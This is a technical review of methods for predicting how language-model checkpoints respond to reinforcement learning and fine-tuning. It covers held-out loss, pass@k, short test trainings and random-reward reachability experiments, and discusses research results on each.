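The general trend briefly reversed in Craftax. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, fell behind at three times that compute, and led again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon, which earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another would have needed little extra capacity, so the smaller model could benefit from playing more games for the same compute. The researchers left the smallest budget out of their Craftax fits for this reason, and they doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

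### How much compute a large gain takes

In a much broader estimate from October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that raising a model's score on a typical reasoning benchmark from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model reason for longer when it answers would achieve the same gain with about 100 times as much compute per answer.

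Ord based the training figure on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. For o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33 to 66 per cent. On another version of the test, a chart covering o1 and o3 shows scores rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase. At these rates, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take increases of about 4,000-fold and 7,000-fold respectively, so Ord's figure of 10,000 is a round number.

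Ord's estimate looks very different from the sigmoid curves. On the main curve of Khatri and colleagues, going from 20 to 80 per cent of the total gain takes only about four times as much compute. But that curve has a ceiling of 0.61, so no amount of compute would take the run to a success rate of 80 per cent. The developer would have to raise the ceiling, perhaps with a larger model or longer answers. Ord's estimate covers a change in the score itself, over a much wider range of compute and across more than one model.

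Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a companion essay by Ord, suggests why reinforcement learning might need so much compute. Late in pretraining, each token gives a model up to about 3 bits of new information. A success-or-failure reward gives at most 1 bit per answer, and reaches that maximum only when the policy succeeds half the time, which is also when reward variance is greatest. For a 10,000-token answer, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a hundred times less for a million-token task. These upper limits on available information don't predict how much a model learns. Ord also points out that knowing whether an attempt succeeded may be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment, and that partial credit could supply more information.

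The main objection to the 10,000-fold figure is that comparisons between released models mix several causes. A newer model may also have better pretraining, better practice problems and a more efficient training method, and it may reason for longer before answering. Ord himself attributes most of the gain from reinforcement learning to longer reasoning. Compute alone would need to increase by more than the charts suggest if other improvements produced part of the rise from o1 to o3, though a better training method might need much less compute if the older one was approaching a low limit on performance. Separating these causes would take runs that start from the same checkpoint, keep the answer length fixed and vary only the amount of training. Another problem is that OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of its original o1 chart.

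## Predict later gains from a checkpoint as it stands

A fitted curve forecasts a run that has already begun. A developer choosing one of several fine-tuned checkpoints for reinforcement learning has no such curve and usually picks the checkpoint with the highest score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies often give fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to separate teams, each working to improve its own scores. This division works only if the checkpoint with the highest score after fine-tuning is also the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

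### How the current score fails

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned the models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, trained them further with GRPO, and compared average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after GRPO. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, checkpoints that scored higher before GRPO tended to score higher after it, but the earlier score explained only 43 per cent of the variation in final scores.

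Repetition was part of the problem. Eight epochs, or passes through the same examples, gave a higher fine-tuned score than two epochs but a clearly lower score after reinforcement learning. With Mistral-NeMo-12B, the fine-tuned score kept rising for four epochs, while the final score stopped improving after two. But for the same compute, two epochs on half the examples generally beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

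Short examples had a similar effect. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns from them quickly, and its score rises faster than with randomly chosen examples. But it then gains much less from reinforcement learning and ends with a lower score. Many methods for selecting fine-tuning data favour simple examples of this kind.

Too much fine-tuning can hurt later reinforcement learning in other subjects too. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, pass@1 after GRPO was 9.1 per cent lower when training started from a five-epoch checkpoint than from a three-epoch one. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares reinforcement learning runs that started from checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. The runs from the 1-epoch and 16-epoch checkpoints collapsed, although the 16-epoch checkpoint had a higher pass@1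 than the 8-epoch one.

How long to fine-tune is still in dispute. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) splits the final ceiling into two parts:

final ceiling = fine-tuned score + remaining gain from reinforcement learning

Longer fine-tuning raises the first part and eventually shrinks the second. In that paper's experiments, fine-tuning until the score levelled off gave the highest final scores, even though reinforcement learning then added little. Fine-tuning well past that point on easy problems quickly lowered the ceiling. A checkpoint that starts high enough can therefore be worth choosing even if its expected gain is small.

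### Held-out loss and pass@k

Kang and colleagues propose two replacements for the current benchmark score. The first is the model's loss, or average prediction error, on worked solutions that the developer kept out of fine-tuning. Measuring it takes little compute because the model only has to assign probabilities to existing text. As the researchers added epochs, this loss eventually rose sharply while the benchmark score was still improving. Checkpoints with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning.

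A simple case suggests why. Suppose a solution can continue in two equally good ways, each found in half of the held-out examples. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, while a model that gives one 0.98 and the other 0.02 has an average loss of 1.97. Both models can reach the right answer, so their scores may be equal. But the second model's answers vary less, so more of its GRPO groups have identical rewards.

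The other predictor is pass@k with a large k. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem and used them to estimate pass@64. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of 256, pass@1 is 0.4 per cent and pass@64 is 25 per cent. With four correct answers, they are 1.6 and 69 per cent. Kang and colleagues expected pass@64 to predict later gains because GRPO needs some correct answers to learn from, and then trains the model to reliably give answers that it previously found only occasionally.

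To test the predictors, they fitted a straight line to some of the checkpoints and predicted the final scores of the others. The table shows the average share of variation that the predictions explained:

| What differed between checkpoints | Model | Current score | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
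| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.58 | not comparable | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.73 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Both predictors also ranked checkpoints more accurately. Their rank correlations with the final scores were 0.90 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for the current score.

Held-out loss works for choosing between amounts of training on a single dataset. It can't compare checkpoints trained on different datasets, because a model usually predicts text from its own dataset better, however well it would do after reinforcement learning. Pass@64 works for both kinds of choice but needs at least 64 answers per problem, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long. Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@k. A developer who needs a predicted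 score as well as a ranking has to put a few checkpoints through reinforcement learning and fit a line to the results.

These are large improvements, but each comparison in the table uses only 10 to 17 checkpoints. For Mistral and the number of epochs, the pass@64 figure varied so much with the choice of checkpoints that 0.57 is only a rough estimate. The experiments also cover only mathematics and GRPO.

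### Whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities

Pass@k can be a useful predictor of a checkpoint's later gains even if it doesn't limit them. It is a limit only if reinforcement learning mostly makes existing answers more likely. If training can produce new abilities, a model may learn to reliably solve problems that it failed in all 64 attempts before training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning only reweights solutions the base model can already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained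 version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one correct answer also had correct reasoning. In a check of only two problems, the base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, pass@k stayed above the base model's as k grew.

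Later measurements support the pattern at larger k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tracks four GRPO runs on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. All four fell behind the 1.5-billion-parameter base model at about k = 200 and stayed behind. A fine-tuned version was still ahead by 24 problems at k = 4,096. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 GSM8K problems that a model began to solve after reinforcement learning. It already got them right 23.5 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30 to 41 per cent, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

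Others argue that these runs were too short or had the wrong starting point. The 2025 paper *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and the 2026 survey *Beyond the Black Box* describes evidence that long training with periodic policy resets can lead to strategies absent from the base model. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether the trained model would overtake the base model with much more training.

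The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the starting checkpoint. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters and applied GRPO to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent, and pass@32 rose too. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints did not improve at all, and the 18 per cent excludes them. When they fine-tuned the model first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that fine-tuning narrows the range of answers more than reinforcement learning does. Base models with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning, so pass@k remained a useful predictor even where reinforcement learning raised it above the base model's supposed ceiling.

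*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at sub-tasks it already solves sometimes, and so let it complete longer tasks that it could not complete before. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, which gives a pass@64 of 6 per cent. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model completes all ten in 35 per cent of attempts.

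Experiments with agents (models that use tools over several turns) fit this account. After reinforcement learning, the search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent beat the base model at 64 attempts on one category of question, but the capability boundary did not move on another.

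Most of this evidence for new capabilities stops at 64 attempts or fewer, and the four GRPO runs above were also ahead of their base models until about 200 attempts. The two sides therefore often measure different things. A result at 16 attempts shows that training made solutions much easier to reach, which may be all a developer needs, but it can't show that the base model would never have found them.

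A model can also learn something useful even when its pass@k falls. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 competition problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10 to 20 per cent, but at k = 256 the base and trained models were level, at 61.6 and 61.4 per cent. They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4 per cent of the time. This combination kept most of the gain in pass@1 and solved 67.5 per cent at k = 256. That was significantly better than the trained model, though the lead over the base model fell just short of statistical significance.

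Pass@k seems a reasonable approximate ceiling for reinforcement learning on single-answer mathematics after heavy fine-tuning. Treating it as one is much riskier for early checkpoints, long training runs and agents.

### Four regimes between eliciting and creating

Li and Liu (2026) try to make the dispute more precise in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They use the exponential formula from the strategy model to describe training that stays close to the base model. Under this formula, an answer that earns a reward of 1 but starts out 1,000 times less likely than a competitor that earns 0 overtakes it when t exceeds ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At t = 5 the competitor is still nearly seven times as likely, and at t = 10 the better answer is 22 times as likely. A benchmark score can therefore jump suddenly when training only reweights answers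 the base model could already give.

Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what a model can produce in practice, given limits on sampling, search and training. They call this its accessible support and distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Before training | What it takes to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model already behaves as intended under ordinary sampling, and the examples cover this behaviour | Either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can make the behaviour more consistent |
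| Tail reweighting | Correct answers are rare but appear in a large sample | Rewards can make them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success requires a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes | Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps must make the whole path reachable |
| Unsupported | The model has no practical way to produce the behaviour | The model needs new data, tools or further pretraining |

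Pass@k is most informative about tail reweighting. When success lies behind a barrier, pass@k may be close to zero whether or not the next stage will succeed, because that depends on the search or intermediate rewards the developer adds. Forecasters also can't tell which regime applies from the name of the training method. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, for example, can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, as in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

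The regimes are a way of classifying evidence, and Li and Liu offer no single measurement that separates them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested one possibility, measuring the component skills separately. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first digit, then used GRPO to train them to carry out sequences of both. Before GRPO, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none completed a mixed sequence on any of 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Two of the three learned nothing from GRPO.

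This changed after fine-tuning on only 100 examples of mixed sequences. Qwen3-1.7B then had a pass@64 of 18 per cent, and GRPO raised its pass@1 from 6 to 45 per cent. The component skills alone were not enough, and Qu doesn't claim that measuring them predicts gains better than pass@k does. Measuring them can still help a developer decide how to respond to a low pass@k, because a model that lacks a skill needs different examples from one that can't combine the skills it has.

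### Signs that a predictor has failed on a new model family

The third model in Qu's experiment, Gemma-3-1B, had a pass@64 of zero on the test problems before GRPO and a pass@1 of 48 per cent afterwards. Before GRPO, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start learning. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, there was a 64 per cent chance that none of its 9,600 answers to the test problems would be correct. Developers should therefore report how many answers they sampled when they find a pass@k of zero, and should measure pass@k on the problems that reinforcement learning will use.

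A predictor can also fail by barely changing when the outcomes do. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then gave every checkpoint the same GRPO training. Pass@64 before GRPO stayed between 90 and 93 per cent. With more fine-tuning, pass@1 before GRPO rose from 15 to 19 per cent, but the best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 81 to 48 per cent. In a fuller evaluation after training, with 128 answers per problem, the drop was only from 60 to 55 per cent, so the harm is less certain than it first appears. Still, neither pass@1 nor pass@64 identified the better starting point.

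The same procedure on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B left the checkpoints in the same order as before GRPO. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to how often groups of answers earn identical rewards. With eight answers per group, more than half the groups contain no correct answer once the success rate falls below 8.3 per cent, because 0.917⁸ is 0.5. The most heavily fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint dropped below that rate early in GRPO, while every DeepSeek checkpoint started above 35 per cent. The Qwen checkpoint also had the lowest entropy before GRPO, so entropy is worth measuring alongside pass@k, although Aphale and Liu don't expect their cut-off to apply to other models.

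When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, its score rose substantially, but checkpoints trained on different numbers of examples had almost the same score after reinforcement learning, and extra epochs lowered the final score. They left this model out of their statistical tests. When final scores are nearly equal, even a good predictor will show a low correlation, so the developer should compare the predictor's errors with the variation between repeated runs before deciding that it has failed.

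To check a predictor on a new model family, a developer can write down its forecasts for about five checkpoints and then train them all with reinforcement learning. With five checkpoints, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of being entirely correct, compared with 1 in 6 for three. The checkpoints should cover a wide range of predicted results and include pairs that the predictor and the current score rank differently.

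The prediction fails most clearly when checkpoints finish in the reverse of the predicted order, with gaps larger than those between repeated runs. A final pass@1 well above the starting pass@k on the same problems would show that pass@k was not a ceiling. If checkpoints with equal pass@k finish at different levels depending on how many epochs they had, the surrogate condition has failed, and the developer needs to measure something else as well. Errors all in the same direction are less serious, because refitting the line for the new family may correct them.

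Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs took up to five days each, so five of them may take more compute than the choice of checkpoint justifies. A short trial run takes less compute and directly measures how the checkpoint responds to training. It may also reveal a loss of the ability to learn, such as after very long pretraining, which neither held-out loss nor pass@k was designed to detect.

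## Measure a checkpoint's response with short test training

Held-out loss, pass@k and entropy describe a checkpoint before further training. A more direct way to learn how it will respond to more training is to copy it, train the copy briefly and measure what changed. A checkpoint's training response is the change in capability caused by a stated amount and kind of training.

This response depends on the model as well as on the training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* compares 18 post-training runs on two base models. Runs from the same base model largely improved on the same rarely solved problems, even though different groups had used different methods. But on problems that both base models sometimes solved, the average gains for one model correlated at only 0.25 with those for the other. Gains were also harder to predict than final scores. Signals available before training explained 54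 to 58 per cent of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 24 to 30 per cent of that in gains.

### Why equal scores limit any forecast

Suppose two checkpoints both score 40 on a test, but the same training would raise one score by 2 points and the other by 10. A forecast based only on the current score must be the same for both, so it will be wrong for at least one of them by 4 points or more, which is half the difference between the two gains. A forecast of a 6-point gain is off by 4 points for both, and any other forecast is further off for one of them.

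Liu and colleagues prove this for any number of capabilities. Let a and b be the two responses, each a list of changes in capability, let y be the forecast, and let |a − b| be the distance between a and b.

1. The checkpoints have the same scores, so the forecast y is the same for both.
2. Going from a to b by way of y is never shorter than going directly, so |a − b| ≤ |a − y| + |y − b|.
3. If both errors were smaller than half of |a − b|, they would add up to less than |a − b|, which contradicts step 2.

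Scores therefore can't predict responses exactly unless all checkpoints with equal scores respond the same way. The proof uses no special property of scores, so the same limit applies to pass@k, entropy or any other set of measurements. Only experiments can establish how often checkpoints with equal measurements respond differently, and by how much.

### Four standard trainings

Liu and colleagues make four copies of a checkpoint and train each briefly on a different kind of artificial task: converting data between formats, applying two rules in a row, rewriting symbols or summarising tables. These tasks stay the same whatever training the developer is considering. Each short training run lasts eight updates and uses 32 examples. It changes only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, and leaves the model's original parameters fixed.

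The researchers then measure each copy on mathematics, code, science, reading and general text, with 32 examples of each. They define capability as the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of the correct text, so higher is better. They record the five starting scores and the 20 changes that the four trainings produce in them.

Measuring five capabilities also detects side effects. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on mathematics, the average score on six tests of other subjects fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, but it barely changed when they used reinforcement learning instead.

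The 20 changes become a forecast through data from other model families, on which the researchers have run both the four test trainings and the target training (the one whose effect they want to predict). They use two methods. The first is a weighted sum:

forecast change = w₁ × change after test 1 + … + w₄ × change after test 4

Each target training has its own four weights, and the same weights apply to all five capabilities. For example, suppose the four tests change the mathematics score by 0.02, 0.05, −0.01 and 0.03, and the target training's weights are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.2. The forecast change in mathematics is then 0.01 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.006 = 0.066.

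The second method, which Liu and colleagues call the direct readout, uses a separate set of weights to predict each capability from all 20 changes. It fits 100 weights for each target training instead of four, so it can represent more patterns but can also fit noise more easily.

### Tests on unseen model families

The researchers developed the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, using 27 checkpoints from each, which they made by putting each model through three sequences of small training runs. The targets were short training runs on mathematics, code, science and reading questions, again with eight updates each. They fitted the weights for each model family on the other two families.

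Both methods had a mean squared error 39.4 per cent lower than forecasts from current scores, but those forecasts were poor. Predicting the average response in the other two families for every checkpoint did almost as well as the test training, with a typical error of 7.90, compared with 7.77 for the direct method and 9.99 for scores. The researchers also shuffled the test results among checkpoints before fitting a version that used both scores and test results. The shuffled data did at least as well as the real data about 60 per cent of the time for OLMo, but rarely for Qwen and Mistral.

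The next tests were stricter. Liu and colleagues recorded all their forecasts for two new families, GLM-4-9B and Granite-3.1-8B, before running any target training on them. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) errors, where 1 is the standard deviation of responses in the three development families:

| Forecast based on | GLM-4-9B | Granite-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Current scores | 1.339 | 1.172 |
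| Average response of matching checkpoints in other families | 0.939 | 0.692 |
| Test trainings, direct method | 0.712 | 0.544 |
| Test trainings, weighted sum | 0.624 | 0.634 |

On GLM, the direct method reduced mean squared error by 71.8 per cent compared with predicting from current scores, and the weighted sum reduced it by 78.3 per cent. Without squaring, the typical errors fell by about half. On Granite, the direct method's typical error was 0.544, less than half the 1.172 from current scores.

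The second row of the table gives a baseline that is harder to beat. It predicts the new model's response from those of checkpoints in other families at the same point in the same sequence of small trainings, without any test training on the new model. Relative to this baseline, the two methods reduced mean squared error by 43 and 56 per cent on GLM, and by 38 and 16 per cent on Granite. The test trainings therefore add information, though the gain is smaller than in the headline figures. A developer will seldom have such checkpoints, so this baseline is also harder to beat than most of those available in practice.

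Forecasts of whether a capability would rise or fall were less reliable. Liu and colleagues averaged the success rates on rises and on falls, so guessing would score 0.5. On GLM, the weighted sum scored 0.754, compared with 0.366 for current scores, but on Granite the two were nearly equal, at 0.657 and 0.654.

They also used the forecasts to choose among the four target trainings. On Granite, forecasts that combined the scores with the test results identified the best training 64 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for scores alone. The matching checkpoints did slightly better, at 65 per cent.

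### The reversed forecast for science

On GLM, the weighted sum predicted the wrong direction for all 28 clear changes caused by science training. The direct method, using the same test results, got all 28 directions right, and so did the forecast from current scores.

To check whether chance had produced the reversal, the researchers repeated the science training four more times from each of the 27 checkpoints. At every checkpoint, its effect on the science score had the same sign all five times. The problem seemed to be in the science weights, which pointed in very different directions when fitted on different pairs of development families, so no single set of weights described how science training related to the four tests.

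For each target training, Liu and colleagues then chose the direct method if it had beaten the weighted sum on at least two of the three development families, and the weighted sum otherwise. They therefore used the direct method for code and science, and the weighted sum for mathematics and reading. They fixed these choices before running the target trainings on Granite, where this combination of methods had a typical error of 0.554.

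That was better than the weighted sum alone but slightly worse than the direct method alone. Applying the same choices to GLM after the fact would have given about 0.59, better than either method alone. Choosing by subject looks sensible, but two families are too few to establish it. A later analysis of all five families estimated that a common set of weights captured 80 per cent of the signal for code training but only 27 per cent for science. Before applying the weighted sum to a new family, a developer should check that the weights are similar across the earlier families.

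### What further training can reach

Short test trainings measure a small step from the present checkpoint. A developer may also want to know how far a longer training could take it, which is its reachability. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, define this as

reachability = highest value, over the allowed methods, of [ average final score within the budget ]

The limits on training methods can cover what information the training supplies, such as whether it reveals which answers are right. Subtracting the checkpoint's current score from its reachability gives the reachable gain. Nobody can try every allowed method, but the average result of any one of them is a lower bound on reachability.

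The experiments train checkpoints with two kinds of reward. One gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other decides every reward by a coin toss. Surprisingly, coin-toss rewards can also raise scores, and researchers have offered several explanations. Mao and colleagues use them to measure what a model can already nearly do, without teaching it the task. These random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, because repeating a run with the same random draws but a different answer key would produce identical updates.

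When coin flips set the rewards, swapping heads and tails for any group of answers reverses the update computed from those rewards. These updates therefore average zero before the training software rescales them, but individual runs can still end far apart.

The main experiments used saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which the researchers trained for 500 updates on artificial arithmetic word problems. They then tested it on 200 others, always taking the model's most likely next token. The table shows percentages of correct answers for six of the 37 checkpoints, from four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones:

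| Training so far | Before | Correct rewards: mean | Correct rewards: best | Random rewards: mean | Random rewards: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 31.1 | 55.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 40.3 | 77.5 |
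| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 13.8 | 23.5 |

The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5 per cent. After training with the same correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5 and 55 per cent. Reachability concerns the averages, which were 5.3 and 31.1 per cent. If those averages held over many runs, any forecast based on the score alone would be off by at least about 13 percentage points for one or both checkpoints.

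The later checkpoint did better in all four pairs of runs, but chance alone would make four differences point the same way one time in eight. Mao and colleagues also matched the checkpoints only on the score from their most likely answers and didn't compare their pass@k, which might have differed. The random-reward test would not have shown the difference, because both checkpoints averaged 3.0 per cent after it.

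### Three stages of pretraining

Mao and colleagues divide the checkpoints into three stages. A "dormant" checkpoint, such as the one at 34 billion tokens, gains little from either correct or random rewards. A "receptive" checkpoint gains from correct rewards but hardly at all from random ones. At the end of pretraining, for example, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. An "autodidactic", or self-taught, checkpoint gains from both, as the model did early in mid-training.

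The result for the last stage is the least reliable. The average gain of 26.8 points early in mid-training came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59 and 77.5 per cent, while two others fell to 5 per cent or less. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three. A chart of the best runs makes this stage look much steadier than it was. It also favours random rewards, because their best run is picked from eight and the best correct-reward run from only four.

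How early a checkpoint responds to test training depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, training with correct rewards barely improved arithmetic, but it raised accuracy on questions about invented people and cities from 3 to about 97 per cent. On programming problems, most pretraining checkpoints stayed near zero with either reward, while all 16 runs that started from mid-training checkpoints and used correct rewards reached at least 16.5 per cent.

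Two other models followed a similar order but with different timing. SmolLM2-1.7B became receptive only at the last of four checkpoints, and OLMo-3-7B gained substantially from random rewards only late in mid-training. In supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2, training on full solutions became effective earlier than on solutions with the numbers hidden. The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence because no results for individual runs survive and the conditions may not match those of the reinforcement learning runs.

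These changes may not reflect better arithmetic. OLMo-2's mid-training data included similar word problems, and the main scoring method accepted a correct number in almost any format. Fifteen of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training ended at 50 per cent or higher under this method, and all 15 fell below 50 per cent when the scorer required the requested answer line.

### Identical answers and identical rewards

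A stronger checkpoint might improve more simply because it generates better answers to learn from. To remove this difference, Mao and colleagues used the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each generated a set of answers, and both then trained on each set, with the same coin tosses and the same initial adapter. The researchers did this 16 times. Scores are percentages:

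| Source of answers | Checkpoint trained | Before | Mean after | Best after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 18.0 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 27.2 | 57.0 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers, so answer quality can't fully explain the difference. But the averages are much less striking than the best runs, and only one of six comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that comparison, both checkpoints learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers, and the mid-training checkpoint changed more, up or down.

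The starting scores also depended heavily on the scoring rule. Some models answered a question and then invented another, and the scorer could take its number from the invented one. When the researchers counted only the text before the new question, the pretraining checkpoint, which had looked weaker, started well ahead, at 41.5 per cent against 14.5 for the mid-training checkpoint. The two still responded differently to identical training. The pretraining checkpoint fell to between 21 and 29 per cent, while the mid-training one rose to between 38 and 39.

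Another experiment varied the prompts, starting from the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5 per cent. The researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Half of the 32 random-reward runs ended more than 10 points above or below the starting score. The best reached 68.5 per cent, but the average fell to 17.5 per cent. When the researchers also replaced the instruction with random tokens, every run stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The response therefore depends on both the checkpoint and the prompts, so a test should use prompts like those planned for the real training.

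### Choosing the length, repeats and budget

The number of repeats needed depends mostly on the kind of training. In Liu and colleagues' eight-update supervised tests, the median signal was about 29 times the noise, so one run of each test is usually enough. Reinforcement learning results vary far more between runs. The four correct-reward runs from the 839-billion-token checkpoint ended at 55, 33.5, 16.5 and 19.5 per cent, a standard deviation of about 18 points. If two checkpoints both varied this much, estimating the difference between their averages to within about 5 points would take around 100 runs from each.

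Fewer runs are enough to detect a large difference. With six pairs of runs, chance alone would make all the differences point the same way only one time in 32. The developer should report the average and every individual result, because the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts. These tests can take little compute on small models. Mao and colleagues used about 17 GPU hours for all 64 runs in the experiment with identical answers, plus preliminary tests.

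The four standard tests use 32 updates in total, while each target training in Liu and colleagues' experiments used eight. Running four target trainings would have taken the same number of updates and measured the responses directly, without forecasting. The standard tests therefore save training only when a developer is considering more than four short trainings for the same checkpoint, or much longer ones. Using fewer tests saves compute but reduces accuracy. In development, the version that also used current scores had a typical error of 9.1 with one test and 8.3 with four.

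Extrapolating from short tests to longer training is difficult. When Liu and colleagues used 4 updates for both the tests and the targets, the typical error was 45 per cent lower than when predicting from scores, but with 16 updates for both, it was only 25 per cent lower. Responses also did not grow in proportion to the number of updates, and assuming that they did gave a median relative error of about 75 per cent. None of these experiments went beyond 16 updates, so they provide no direct evidence about a training stage that lasts thousands.

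*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses data from past runs to predict the result of full training from a short test. It combines 10 measurements from a 100-update test, such as how quickly the loss falls, with 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and how many near-duplicates it contains. On 370 held-out fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the typical error in the predicted final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 1.47 percentage points, and 95 per cent of forecasts were within 3 points. Those runs all started from the same model, so the result supports using the method to compare datasets and training settings more than it supports using it to compare checkpoints.

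The past runs take the most compute. In an example with 10 candidates, six of them failures, Luo and colleagues reduce the total from about 30 GPU hours to 18.7, saving about 1.1 hours per candidate. Collecting 1,000 past runs at three hours each would take 3,000 GPU hours, and a developer would have to screen about 2,700 candidates to save that much. A developer who already keeps records of such runs avoids this step. The learned relation must also meet the surrogate condition, so checking it for a new training objective requires new full runs.

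Without such records, a developer can measure the response at several lengths. For example, they can use the results after 50 and 100 updates to forecast the result after 200. If that forecast fails, there is little reason to trust one for 2,000. A checkpoint with a very low success rate needs a longer reinforcement learning test, because the first updates may contain almost no correct answers. For the same reason, calling a checkpoint "dormant" means only that it gained little within 500 updates.

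Early gains can also disappear. Of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training, 35 reached 50 per cent at one of the checks made every 100 updates, but only 15 were still at that level at the end. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues gave correct rewards for the first 50 updates and random rewards for the next 450. One run scored 90.5 per cent after 100 updates and 3 per cent after 500. A test that stopped after 100 updates would have measured a real improvement that the rest of the training undid.

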